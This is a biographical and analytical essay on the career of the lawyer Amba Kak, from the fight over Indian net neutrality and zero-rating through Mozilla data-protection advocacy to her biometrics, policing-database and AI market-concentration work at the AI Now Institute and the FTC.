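# Amba Kak's career, from Indian internet policy to co-leading the AI Now Institute

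## Net neutrality and her legal training in India and at Oxford

Amba Kak is an Indian lawyer who works on technology policy. She and Sarah Myers West lead the AI Now Institute (AI Now), an AI policy research institute in New York. Before working on AI, Kak spent several years on the question of whether internet providers may charge less for access to one website than to another.

### Training

Kak took a combined BA and LLB degree at the National University of Juridical Sciences (NUJS) in Kolkata, where she edited the NUJS Law Review. In her final year, according to Rhodes House's profile *Amba Kak*, she won the Google Policy Fellowship, awarded each year to one student in India interested in internet policy. She spent it at the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore. After graduating, she coordinated the legal cell of the National Campaign for People's Right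 to Information, which presses for public access to government records. She had also written an article, then awaiting publication, on the Unique Identity project, the scheme behind India's Aadhaar number. According to *Amba Kak* from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, she also did legal research for two unnamed high-level government committees.

She went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar in the class of 2014, the first from NUJS in seven years by Legally India's count. There she took the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), which despite its name is a master's-level degree for people who already have a law degree. ITU's biography lists it as a "Bachelors in Civil Law", and AI Now's *Amba Kak* lists it as a "Masters in Law (BCL)". She also took an MSc in the Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute, with a thesis on mobile data pricing in India.

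### Free Basics and the 2016 ban

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must not discriminate between the content, services or applications they carry. A mobile operator breaks this rule if it blocks a rival's calling app or slows a video site down until the site pays. Zero-rating means charging nothing, or less than the normal rate, for mobile data used on chosen sites or services. It is a harder case because it slows nobody's traffic and gives some people free data.

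The best-known example was Facebook's Free Basics, an app that gave people with no data plan stripped-down versions of Facebook and a selection of other sites. Other offers are narrower. *“Free Internet” and the Costs to Media Pluralism* (2018), a report Kak later wrote with Daniel O'Maley of the Center for International Media Assistance, points out that a customer with unmetered Facebook can read a headline there but has to pay for data to follow the link to the newspaper. Money rarely passes between the operator and the platform in these deals. The operator gets a selling point, and the platform gets users and their data.

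Facebook brought the service to India in early 2015 as Internet.org, with the operator Reliance Communications. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) was consulting on internet services at the time, and Save the Internet, a loose coalition of entrepreneurs and activists, got more than a million people to email TRAI in support of net neutrality. Facebook renamed the service Free Basics that September. In December TRAI opened a second consultation, on pricing, and told Reliance to suspend the service. Facebook responded with billboards, full-page newspaper advertisements and a button that let its users send TRAI a ready-made message of support. *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'* reports that TRAI received 1.35 million of these messages and complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated poll".

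On 8 February 2016 TRAI prohibited operators from charging different prices for data according to its content, with exemptions for emergency services and closed networks. It reasoned partly that people cannot judge the internet until they have used it, so a disclosure notice would do little to help someone who has seen only part of it choose between that part and the whole. TRAI also observed that internet users publish as well as read. Few countries went this far; the United States and the European Union assessed zero-rated offers case by case.

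Kak took part in this fight as a campaigner and researcher. Waging Nonviolence's *How India saved the Internet* (2016) places her in the small group around the activist Nikhil Pahwa and the lawyer Apar Gupta that started the campaign. Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society thanked her, among others, for discussions that contributed to his *Regulatory Perspectives on Net Neutrality*. She published an op-ed in the Business Standard, *Is Free Basics the access that users want* (2015), on 30 December 2015, at the height of Facebook's advertising, arguing that limited access curtails people's ability to contribute their own local content.

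### The Oxford thesis

The title of that op-ed was a question Kak had already asked some users. In an Indian newspaper article, Mark Zuckerberg defended Free Basics by arguing that some internet is surely better than none (Reisinger, 2015, *Zuckerberg Makes Plea for Free Internet in India*). Kak's thesis, finished earlier that year, dealt with a similar product, cheap data packs that work only on Facebook or WhatsApp. One such pack cost 46 rupees for a month of WhatsApp with a limit of 200 megabytes, according to the Centre for Internet and Society.

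She interviewed 20 users, 11 retailers who sold mobile top-ups, and marketing executives at 4 operators that offered the packs. The executives told her the packs had sold poorly but thought it was too early to draw conclusions. Users' answers depended on what other internet access they had. People with a connection at home or at university were happy with a cheap Facebook pack on their phones because they could use the rest of the internet elsewhere. People whose phone was their only way online wanted the full internet, and most turned the packs down even where an unrestricted plan cost more. The fullest published summary of the interviews is *Finally, some research on Zero Rated offers and users. And it's surprising* (2015), from LIRNEasia, a policy research group in Sri Lanka.

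Instead, the most popular plans among these users lasted between one and seven days and gave access to every site. One interviewee wanted to add their village to a map, students stayed up all night downloading films, and another user found Wikipedia after months of exploring. Kak took this to mean that people short of money are more willing to limit how much they use the internet than how much of it they can reach.

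In Kak's interviews, people with no other internet access were the least interested in the limited packs, which appealed to people who were already connected. This is hard to reconcile with the defence that some access is better than none, because if partial access mainly helps people who have nothing else, they should have been the most interested in it. Her findings also cast doubt on the idea, common at the time, that newcomers only want social media.

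But Kak also found that many users did not understand how operators billed for data and feared that a restricted pack would bring unexpected charges. Even experienced users suspected the operators of cheating. The executives agreed that confusion was one reason for the weak sales. Some people may therefore have refused the packs because they feared the charges, not because they preferred an open internet, and they might have bought a clearer product.

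Oxford gave the thesis a distinction, but its twenty interviews cannot settle the question. They can show that a preference exists and how people reason their way to it, but not how common it is. LIRNEasia warned that the sample did not represent India or even its young urban users. Kak's interviewees were also choosing among plans that cost money, while Free Basics was supposed to be for people who cannot afford even a one-day plan and so face a different choice.

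A larger survey the following year produced mostly similar results. The Web Foundation's *The data packages users really want* (2016) surveyed 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, including India, and found that 12% of zero-rating customers were using the internet for the first time. If given free data, 82% of respondents preferred a limit on time or volume to a limit on which sites they could open. The Web Foundation had lobbied TRAI against zero-rating, and the survey did not single out the poorest users, so it shares some of the thesis's limitations. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the view that zero-rating is the main way people get online.

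It does leave room for a more modest defence. Twelve per cent is a lot of people if an offer has millions of customers. Goodman (2017) argues that a blanket ban can be regressive, because it takes a benefit away from users even where the risk to competition is small. Goodman would still forbid zero-rating where the risk is greatest, for instance when a broadband company favours its own content over a competitor's. *Beyond ‘zero sum’* similarly concludes that, in poorer countries, zero-rating may be tolerable in some markets as a short-term way to get people online and intolerable in others. Facebook told TRAI that its data from more than 35 countries showed Free Basics users moving on to the wider internet, but it submitted those figures in its own defence, so they deserve some caution. Kak's interviews are better evidence against Facebook's claim than against Goodman's. They suggest that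 the packs were a poor product for the people they were meant to help, which alone is not a reason to outlaw them.

### What she did for the regulator

AI Now describes Kak as a former legal adviser to TRAI on net neutrality rules. In a biography published while she was at Mozilla, ITU calls her a legal consultant at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP) who gave research and legal advice to government bodies. The descriptions are compatible, but ITU's is more exact.

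NIPFP is a research institute in New Delhi that supplies analysis to governments. It takes an annual grant from the finance ministry but keeps "an independent non-government character", according to its *Annual Report 2017-18*. Its *Annual Report 2016-17* lists "Amba Uttara Kak" as one of ten team members on a research programme that TRAI sponsored. The programme was to give TRAI policy and research support on regulation and on the economics of telecoms and broadcasting. It began in May 2016, three months after the ban on discriminatory pricing, so Kak had argued for a ban from outside TRAI. There is no evidence that she advised TRAI on the ban or helped to draft it.

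Her work for TRAI concerned what the ban had left open. The 2016 regulation dealt only with prices, so it stopped operators from making Facebook cheaper than its rivals but not from making it faster. In March 2016 the Department of Telecommunications asked TRAI for advice on net neutrality as a whole, and TRAI released a consultation paper on 4 January 2017. Less than three weeks later, Kak and two NIPFP colleagues, Mayank Mishra and Smriti Parsheera, published a guide to it, *TRAI's consultation towards a net neutrality framework in India* (2017).

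They write that operators sometimes have to interfere with traffic. About 97% of India's internet subscribers were on wireless networks, where spectrum is scarce and demand fluctuates, and an operator that did nothing at peak hours would give everyone bad service. The regulator, TRAI, therefore has to separate reasonable traffic management from discrimination, and it had proposed two ways of doing so. Under the "broad" approach, it would set out principles, such as proportionality, transparency and the absence of commercial motives, and test each practice against them. Under the "narrow" approach, it would publish a list of forbidden practices and allow the rest.

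A list of forbidden practices is easier to follow, but it can only cover known practices, and operators may invent new ones that do the same harm. If the list forbids practices with a commercial motive, someone also has to prove the motive. To address this, Kak and her co-authors suggested that when an operator can give no technical reason for interfering with traffic, the regulator could treat that as a sign of a commercial motive.

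Kak and her colleagues illustrated the problem with a dispute from the United States. In 2012 AT&T allowed Apple's video-calling app FaceTime on its mobile network only for customers on certain plans. This looks like discrimination against one application, and many net neutrality advocates said so. But FaceTime came installed on every iPhone, whereas only about a tenth of iPhone users had downloaded Skype, and a FaceTime call used two to four times as much bandwidth as a similar Skype call. A limited release could have been a sensible way to test how much traffic the network could handle. The restriction also operated on the phone rather than in the network, which raises the question of whom the rules should bind. Kak and her colleagues did not say whether AT&T was in the wrong. They used the case to argue that narrow rules fixed in advance are poorly suited to traffic management, and they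 wanted principles that were firm on non-discrimination but could adapt as the industry changed.

On 8 February 2017, a year to the day after the ban, NIPFP brought the two sides together with TRAI officials. The agenda, NIPFP's *Brainstorming Session on Net Neutrality* (2017), lists Kak as moderator of a panel on whether India needed net neutrality rules and what they should be. Her panellists came from Facebook, the mobile operators' association, the Centre for Internet and Society, and the digital rights group Access Now. TRAI's *Recommendations On Net Neutrality* (2017), published that November, started from a general principle of non-discrimination and then set out exceptions for reasonable traffic management, which is closer to the broad approach than to the narrow one. It is impossible to tell how much of this is due to Kak, since NIPFP did not record which of the ten team members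 did what.

### The Mozilla fellowship

By the time TRAI published, she had moved to Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as a technology policy fellow. She started in September 2017, not in 2016 as some accounts say. In *Adding More Policy Firepower to the Mozilla Network*, written about three months after the programme's June launch, Surman and Zarek introduced Kak as its newest fellow, "starting this month", and expected to choose the next cohort in early 2018. The 2017 date also fits with her having been at NIPFP that January and February.

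Her task was to promote net neutrality in India and to work out what other countries could learn from the Indian experience. One result was a report on how regulators around the world had judged zero-rating offers. She announced it in a post titled *Lessons from global practices on “zero-rating”*, dated 14 May, almost certainly in 2018. Zero-rating had originally meant content that cost nothing, but the term had broadened by then, and Kak used it for any discount that depends on what the customer is looking at. Her examples ranged from "Facebook Free" in Nepal to "Music Freedom" in the United States, which covered music streaming services as a class. TRAI's rule bans all such discounts, so the differences between them hardly matter under it. Regulators that judge offers case by case have to decide which differences matter, and Kak's report compared how they had done so.

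The report with O'Maley also came out of the fellowship, though Kak had joined Mozilla's staff as a policy adviser by the time it was published in November 2018. It examines how zero-rating had affected news in India, Burma, the Philippines and Jamaica. O'Maley and Kak drew on a 2017 study of Free Basics in six countries by the advocacy group Global Voices. The app's first page typically carried a few international outlets, such as the BBC and ESPN, and one to three national news sites of uneven quality. All other outlets were behind a button marked "more". O'Maley and Kak were now worried about the platform that decides which newspapers go on the first page, as well as the phone company that carries the traffic. They counted the growing market power of a few such platforms among the main harms of zero-rating.

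## Data protection and biometrics at Mozilla and AI Now, 2017 to 2021

After the fellowship, Kak stayed at Mozilla as a public policy adviser. *Privacy and innovation are not at odds with one another*, a 2018 interview with her in International Finance, describes her job as developing the company's position on laws and political events that affect the internet. She commented on draft laws, wrote for newspapers and spoke to reporters. Mozilla was then pressing for data protection laws in India, Brazil, Kenya and the United States.

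### India's privacy debate

In 2017 India had no comprehensive law on what companies and government could do with people's data, but it did have Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The government had started rolling it out in 2009, when Kak was a law student, and she later recalled how quickly reports of its harm to manual labourers spread (*Potential solutions?* (2020), a blog's repost of an MIT Technology Review article). In a May 2017 op-ed, Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman, and Ankit Gadgil called the scheme "dystopian and dangerous" (*Privacy isn't negotiable*, Mozilla's list of its statements on India).

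Court challenges to Aadhaar raised the question of whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. The government argued that they did not. In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that they did, and that any state interference with that right must have a basis in law and be proportionate. At the time, a ten-member government committee led by a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, was working on a data protection law.

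Kak argued for limits on data collection before the committee reported. In February 2018 she and the law professor Jason Schultz published an op-ed against "big data exceptionalism", the idea that established privacy principles should give way to big data. When Jain asked her in the Business Standard in June what kind of law India needed, Kak put individual rights and a high standard for meaningful consent first, and obligations on entities that handle data second.

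The committee published its draft bill on 27 July 2018. The bill required consent to be free, informed, specific, clear and possible to withdraw. Companies and government could collect only the data they needed for a stated purpose. Biometric data and Aadhaar numbers counted as sensitive. Mozilla (2018) called the bill a strong start but objected to its broad exceptions for government and to a rule that a copy of all personal data must stay in India.

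In October Mozilla (2018) sent the electronics ministry detailed comments, signed by Denelle Dixon, its chief operating officer, Jochai Ben-Avie, its senior global policy manager, and Kak. The main requests concerned four things:

- **Consent.** The bill required privacy notices in regional languages only where "necessary and practicable". Mozilla wanted a notice in every language in which a company offers its service, and deletion of the data when a user withdraws consent.
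- **Duties on companies.** The bill left it largely to companies to decide whether a data breach was harmful enough to report. Mozilla wanted them to log almost every breach for the regulator to inspect, and to tell users directly when the risk was high.
- **Limits on the state.** The government would not need consent to process data for any "service or benefit". Mozilla wanted to confine this to core public functions, since a state insurer could otherwise skip a step that its private competitors had to take. It also wanted a right to object. The committee had feared that refusals would skew official surveys; Mozilla answered with the case of someone who is the only sex worker in a district and does not want to appear in an employment survey.
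- **An independent regulator.** The central government would set the terms of appointment for the officers who impose penalties, and could give the regulator directions on "questions of policy". TRAI operates under a similar clause. Mozilla thought it more dangerous here because a privacy regulator has to be able to fine the government.

Some of the other requests suited Mozilla as a business, such as its request that foreign companies not have to base a data protection officer in India. Mozilla made the submission as a company, so it is hard to say which points were Kak's own. She did raise consent and the regulator's independence in her interview with International Finance. She said that people who must accept convoluted terms or go without a service have not meaningfully consented, and that they need protections that apply "irrespective of what the user 'chooses.'"

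In August 2023 India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which dropped the general requirement to keep a copy of all data in the country. The act lets the central government exempt its own agencies and appoint the members of the enforcement board, which makes it weaker than the 2018 draft on two of Mozilla's four points.

### The move to AI Now

Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, and Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, founded AI Now after a 2016 symposium on the social effects of AI that they organised with the White House. They launched it at New York University in November 2017. They thought people were treating the use of AI in areas such as health care and criminal justice as a purely technical problem, and they wanted lawyers, sociologists and historians to study it too. Biometric Update's *Compendium of biometric case studies with a focus on laws published* lists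 the institute's four subjects as labour and automation, bias and inclusion, safety and critical infrastructure, and rights and liberties.

Kak joined AI Now in 2019, though the month is uncertain. Her title is usually given as director of global policy, but Biometric Update called her "Director of Global Strategy and Programs" in September 2020, and AI Now's website listed her as "Director of Global Policy & Programs" in 2021. AI Now is the better source, but her title may have been different when she joined.

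### *Regulating Biometrics*

Her first large project there was *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection of eight case studies published on 1 September 2020. Kak edited it and wrote the introduction and a long chapter comparing the cases. Three cases concern government systems: Aadhaar, a national face-matching scheme in Australia, and the London police's trial of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time. Two concern privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois. The others cover the Red Cross's policy on collecting biometrics from people who receive aid, American bans on facial recognition, and a campaign by parents in Lockport, New York, against face surveillance in schools.

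Privacy laws are the most common way to regulate biometrics, but many of them apply too late. The GDPR does not treat a photograph as biometric data until someone has processed it into a form that software can use to identify a person, and the Illinois law also excludes photographs. This leaves a gap while companies are building their databases. Clearview AI, for example, took three billion labelled face images from the web without consent. Kak suggests closing the gap with California's definition, which covers any image from which a face template *can* be extracted.

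Data limits could in principle stop a system before anyone builds it. Sweden's data protection authority used them to ban facial recognition for school attendance because there are less intrusive ways of taking a register. The Red Cross decided to store biometrics on a card that people keep and can destroy, rather than in a database. Kak found such decisions rare. Governments usually justify a system on grounds of "security" or "efficiency", and few authorities ask for evidence that it will deliver either. Data collected for one purpose also tends to be used for another. US immigration officers have asked for face searches of driver's licence databases, and India's crime records bureau has said it wants to use Aadhaar in criminal investigations.

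Consent has more force in Illinois, where people can sue companies that use their biometrics without permission, and several have won against large technology firms. But Woodrow Hartzog, who wrote the chapter on the state's law, concludes that it has changed little about how the industry works, because it offers little protection once a person has agreed. The Red Cross stopped relying on consent in emergencies, since someone who needs food cannot freely refuse. Kak applies the same reasoning to systems that only check whether people are who they say they are. These systems make fewer errors than those that pick a stranger out of a crowd, and regulators often consider them safer, but a person who must pass a fingerprint check to collect rations has little choice about it.

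Lawmakers have also tried accuracy tests and human review. A 2020 law in Washington State requires companies to let outsiders test their facial recognition for unfair differences between groups, and to fix any such differences within ninety days. Kak objects that systems which pass these tests often do worse in real conditions. She adds that police use facial recognition disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, so even an accurate system will discriminate. Better tests cannot solve that second problem, but limits on where police use the technology might. On human review, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray found that the people checking matches in London greatly overestimated the system's credibility.

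By July 2020 ten American municipalities had adopted bans. Some moratoria, or temporary bans, run for a fixed period, after which the technology may return even if the legislature has done nothing. Others last until a law passes or a task force reports, but the task force may lack money, authority or members from the communities affected. Most of these measures restrict only government use, and Kak leaves open how they will affect private development. She also describes Microsoft welcoming the Washington law, which critics said had undercut a possible ban.

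**Procurement rules** govern the contracts under which governments buy these systems. Vendors claim trade secrecy, and officials then say they cannot explain what they have bought. Campaigners and some European cities want standard clauses that waive secrecy, along with open bidding and public notice. This part of the comparison is the least developed, because Kak describes what the clauses should contain but has no results from cities that used them.

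Kak favours firm prohibitions alongside consent rules, and wants the people subject to a system to help decide whether it is used. The book's eight cases are good evidence of how particular safeguards fail but poor evidence of how often, because they were chosen for variety rather than to be representative, and the book spends little time on what the systems achieve when they work.

### What carried over from Aadhaar

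The book and the Mozilla documents overlap most on consent. In 2018 Kak wanted duties that apply regardless of what the user agrees to, and in 2020 she praised the GDPR for having them and criticised the Illinois law for having so few. Her doubts about human review also draw partly on Aadhaar. India let local staff override the system manually when a fingerprint failed, but Kak cites research showing that they often turned people away instead. She lists manual labourers among the groups for whom biometric systems fail most often, which is consistent with her memory of the early reports.

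Kak's view of what a privacy law can do changed more. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar but restricted its use by private companies. The government had told the judges that a data protection law would protect privacy. Speaking to International Finance, Kak treated this as a useful commitment, because the law would then have to bind the government too. She asked for "sensible limits" on Aadhaar, and Mozilla's submission did not propose ending it. Two years later Kak wrote that governments repeatedly offer privacy rules when a court threatens to strike down a system, and that the rules can then legitimise a system nobody has shown to be necessary. She also cited the dissenting judge who had wanted the Aadhaar data destroyed.

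She also complained that Aadhaar's own law arrived "nearly a decade" after the collection of data began. The gap was closer to seven years, from 2009 to 2016, but Parliament was still regulating something that already existed. In 2020 Kak continued to want data protection laws, but she now also asked whether a system should exist at all, drawing as much on the American bans as on India.

### Suspect development systems

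Kak wrote her next major work, *Suspect Development Systems*, with Rashida Richardson, a lawyer and former director of policy research at AI Now. It appeared in the *University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform* in 2022. A suspect development system is an information technology that a government or company uses to manage a vague social risk, such as violence or fraud, and that exposes the people it targets to more suspicion and harsher treatment. It can be an algorithm or a paper file. Richardson and Kak concentrate on databases because regulators and campaigners were paying less attention to them than to AI. For example, when the Chicago police gave up a predictive policing program after public criticism, they announced a new version of their gang database to little protest.

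One of their examples comes from Phoenix, Arizona, where police arrested a group of protesters in October 2020 and entered them in the state gang database as members of a gang called "ACAB". Police and prosecutors had invented the gang from a protest chant.

Indian police stations keep paper registers of "history sheeters", "rowdies" and "bad characters", a practice that goes back to colonial laws branding whole communities as criminal tribes. American gang databases are digital, and California's has more than two hundred fields for each person and can draw diagrams of a suspect's associates.

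*Suspect Development Systems* finds that in both India and the United States, the criteria for listing people are loose enough to let police act on assumptions about a group. An audit in Los Angeles found that the most common reason for listing people was that officers had seen them in "gang areas". Indian habitual offender laws generally require three convictions, but police can get those convictions under "bad livelihood" provisions, which are aimed at suspicious persons and do not require a criminal record. A person listed in India can expect home visits from the police, a greater chance of arrest and worse bail decisions. American police have used gang databases for mass arrests, disproportionately of Black and Latino youth.

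Britain is the third case, and it illustrates the paper's argument against drawing a sharp line between databases and algorithms. London's Gangs Matrix held an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people at a time. Software gave each person a red, amber or green "harm score", and police gave priority to the ten people with the highest scores in each borough.

Richardson and Kak then extend the term to welfare, citizenship and identity databases, including Aadhaar. Gang databases harm the people they list, while Aadhaar harms people who are left out or rejected because of an error. They quote the economist Jean Drèze, who said in 2017 that more than 10% of cardholders in Ranchi district still could not buy their monthly rations a year after the system arrived. The most direct link between Aadhaar and Kak's work on AI is that a person whom the database fails to recognise can be suspected of fraud or of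 not being a citizen.

In *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, Richardson and Kak conclude that the usual remedies, audits and algorithmic impact assessments, miss much of the harm because they don't look closely enough at the institutions that use a system. They propose a fuller review under five headings: technical, legal, political-economic, organisational and social. If a review finds harms that nobody can remedy, they would abolish the system. In their summary, they call the term "deliberately normative".

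That makes the label useful to campaigners but harder to apply neutrally, because harsh treatment is part of the definition and an agency can deny that its treatment is harsh. The boundary is also unclear. *Suspect Development Systems* says that driver's licence databases do not qualify, yet Kak had warned in 2020 about immigration officers searching them. The label would make more sense applied to a use of a database than to the database itself.

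The paper won the Reidenberg-Kerr Award at the 2021 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, before it was published in a journal. Richardson and Kak describe the award as being for the best paper by pre-tenured scholars, which is more exact than the "outstanding scholarship" some accounts mention.

India has since moved further towards applying AI to police records. Rediff (2026) reported in March that the home ministry plans to add AI tools to a new version of the network that connects 17,000 police stations. The tools would link separate cases to a common suspect and build a criminal profile from first information reports, the documents with which Indian police open a case. *Suspect Development Systems* cites a 2018 ruling in which a court observed that police seemed to be registering such reports just to open history sheets or to justify keeping people on them.

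## Concentrated power in AI, the Federal Trade Commission and the leadership of AI Now

On 19 November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that Kak and two AI Now colleagues, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, were joining the agency. Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, became senior adviser on AI to the chair, while Kak and Myers West became senior advisers on AI. With Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, they were to form what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group" in its Office of Policy Planning. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) presented the appointments as a likely sign of more FTC attention to technologies such as facial recognition, the subject of much of Kak's work the year before.

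### A year at the FTC

The FTC has no AI statute to enforce and relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. Jung (2025), in *FTC Authority Over AI*, sorts the agency's powers over AI into investigation, enforcement and rulemaking. The FTC can order companies to explain their business to it, as it later did with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and with Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its enforcement orders can also make companies delete models or algorithms trained on data they improperly obtained or kept. The FTC (2025) lists five such cases under Khan, including ones against WeightWatchers and the doorbell maker Ring.

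Only the commissioners, voting as a body, can set the agency's policy. Khan explained the limits on outside experts in 2022, in a reply to Republican senators who had objected to unpaid consultants in the Office of Policy Planning. The letter from Senator Lee's office (2022) does not name Kak or her AI Now colleagues. According to the FTC reply, such experts could write memos, summarise technical research for case teams and put questions to engineers at companies under investigation, but not determine policy or manage staff. The reply indicates what an outside adviser in that office might do, but it is not evidence that Kak did any of this work.

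Two of the agency's actions during her term concerned subjects she later wrote about. The FTC had challenged the chip company Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a chip designer, arguing that the merger would make it harder for start-ups to develop new technologies, and Nvidia gave up the attempt in February 2022. In August the commissioners voted 3-2 to begin work on a rule about commercial surveillance, the business of collecting and profiting from data about people. In *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the FTC asked the public for evidence of harmful practices. This was the first step in a slow procedure, and Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022), in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, doubted that it would produce a rule soon.

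Kak's role in both, if any, is unclear. The announcement of her appointment did not assign her a particular project, and the agency's list of its technology work under Khan does not attribute any of it to the strategy group. The FTC was already moving in this direction before she arrived. According to the National Law Review, it warned in April 2021 that a lender using a biased algorithm could be breaking the law against credit discrimination.

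Kak and Myers West later wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month at the agency. The release was on 30 November 2022, so they served for about a year.

### Taking over AI Now

Myers West has a doctorate in communication from the University of Southern California and studies the history and economics of the technology industry. Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Myers West* lists a forthcoming book, *Tracing Code*, on the origins of commercial surveillance. She was already at AI Now when Kak joined in 2019 and had co-written its 2018 annual report with Whittaker, Rashida Richardson and others.

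AI Now has not published a clear division of labour between its two leaders. According to her AI Now biography, Kak leads on diagnosing problems of AI and concentrated power and on policy recommendations. But she and Myers West write the institute's main reports together and speak to the press on much the same subjects.

Accounts differ on when Kak took charge, probably because they confuse two changes of title. According to Wikipedia, she became executive director in 2022. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning advocacy groups, lists her as co-executive director from September 2022, when she was still at the FTC, but AI Now's own pages suggest a later date for the joint title. The institute's list of publications and press coverage gives Kak's title as "ED" in November 2023, which agrees with the House of Representatives' listing of her as executive director that October. The same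 list includes a CNN article of 14 February 2024 that calls Myers West managing director, and by 19 April Kak is "co-ED". Kak therefore most likely led the institute with Myers West as managing director until the two became joint heads between mid-February and mid-April 2024. Both still had the joint title in April 2026.

The date AI Now left New York University is less clear. All three advisers came to the FTC from the university's Tandon School of Engineering, so the institute was still there in November 2021. It now operates independently, and its fiscal sponsor, a technology non-profit called Aspiration, receives and administers its grants. InfluenceWatch lists the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network among AI Now's funders.

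### *Confronting Tech Power*

*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) sets out the argument that has guided the institute since. It came out on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Concentrated power is AI Now's term for the hold that a few large firms, mainly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, have over the data, computing power and markets on which AI depends. Kak and Myers West start from the fact that an AI system needs data, a model and a great deal of computing power. If a handful of companies control those inputs, they will have a large say in who can build AI and on what terms.

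This concentration is easiest to see in computing power. Training and running large models takes expensive chips in large data centres, and few companies own enough of them, so the others rent. Kak and Myers West conclude that AI start-ups are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they license their servers from the large firms and mostly compete to be bought by one of them. The large firms can also put pressure on companies that depend on them. Kak and Myers West cite Microsoft, which threatened in March 2023 to restrict customers' access to Bing's search data if they used it to build competing AI products.

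On data, they argue that companies that track what people do online will have an advantage in making consumer AI products, and that these companies buy others partly to increase that advantage. The argument is weaker for chatbots than for targeted advertising, because early chatbots learned largely from text on the public web, which a newcomer could also collect. Kak made a more convincing version in February 2024, when she pointed out that developers were now paying publishers for high-quality text, sometimes seeking exclusive rights, and that small companies could not afford such deals. By this argument, a rich company can get the data even if it has not spent years tracking its users.

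The third advantage is political. Kak and Myers West write that people in Washington had come to treat the large AI companies as national assets in a race with China, and to believe that the government should help these companies and never restrain them. A company can use this belief to oppose a privacy or competition law by saying that the law would help China.

These advantages explain why AI would strengthen firms that are already strong. When a start-up succeeds, the company that rents it servers earns more. Hospitals, schools and government offices that adopt AI products come to depend on the same suppliers, which gives those suppliers influence over policy and makes a failure more dangerous. In 2017, for example, a fault in Amazon's cloud storage took down several healthcare systems, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of the report.

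The remedies follow from this diagnosis:

- **Data minimisation as AI policy.** If data is a source of power, a legal limit on what companies may collect weakens them as well as protecting privacy. It can also make some systems impossible to build. Kak had wanted such limits in India for the sake of individual rights, and here she uses them as competition policy too.
- **Tougher competition law.** Kak and Myers West wanted regulators to block mergers that add to a firm's data advantage, and Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills left over from its previous session.
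- **A reversed burden of proof.** Companies would have to show before release that a product is not harmful, so that journalists and researchers no longer have to find the harm afterwards. Some uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions, would be banned outright.
- **Fewer audits.** Audits leave it to outsiders to find problems, and a company can point to one as a reason not to accept a ban. Kak and Richardson had already called audits inadequate for police databases. Here the worry is that they crowd out stronger rules.

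Kak and Myers West also warn that privacy and competition policies can work against each other. Google's Privacy Sandbox was a plan to limit tracking by other companies in its browser. They argue that it would strengthen Google, which could keep collecting data from its own users while its competitors lost access to tracking data. A privacy regulator reviewing the plan alone might approve it even if a competition regulator would object.

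The recommendations are much more specific about data than about computing power. On computing power, the summary mostly recommends enforcing existing competition law against "structural dependencies", with no description of what a remedy would look like. This gap is significant because the case that AI is concentrated is strongest for computing power, and limiting data collection would not change who owns the chips.

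### New entrants and open models

OpenAI and Anthropic are a problem for this argument. Neither is one of the five companies, yet both make some of the most capable models, and neither has become a division of a larger firm. Open-weight models are another problem. Their developers publish the parameters that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the models. A small company that does this avoids the cost of training, supposedly one of the main barriers to entry. If entry is this easy, the large firms' advantages may be temporary, and rules designed to curb them could burden their challengers.

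AI Now responds that new companies and open models still depend on the established firms. The 2023 report urges policymakers to examine claims of "openness" critically, because generative AI relies on resources that only a few firms have. Even a downloaded model needs chips to run. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google fit this account, and the FTC considered them important enough to investigate. Its staff also concluded that open-weight models have both benefits and pitfalls for competition.

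This answer supports part of the thesis by showing that the large cloud companies can profit from AI whoever makes the best model, and that they have some means of pressuring the companies that do. It does not show that start-ups are mere barnacles. A company can rent Microsoft's servers and still take Microsoft's customers, and a developer with two or three competing suppliers is in a better position than one with a single supplier. Concentration in computing power also does not imply equal concentration in models or in the products built on them, so each needs its own evidence.

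People also disagree about what competition is for. In 2024, according to the AI Now Institute, Myers West told NBC News that she wanted innovation but did not want the incentives of giant companies alone to decide its form. AI Now would still object to a competitive market in which ten companies raced to sell the same kind of surveillance.

### Did AI Now want an "FDA for AI"?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can market it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (August 2024), with an introduction by Myers West and Kak, says that it "does not endorse, one way or another" a new agency for AI. It does not support the statement in TIME's September 2024 profile of Kak that, after the 2023 report, AI Now advocated an FDA-style body to regulate new AI models.

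TIME's mention of "new AI models" is also inaccurate. AI Now found that the FDA's method suits finished applications best, because a regulator can test whether a product works for a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody can list in advance all the harms it might do. AI Now thought financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for those models. It still wanted developers to document these models and their training data, because otherwise nobody could properly evaluate the applications built on them.

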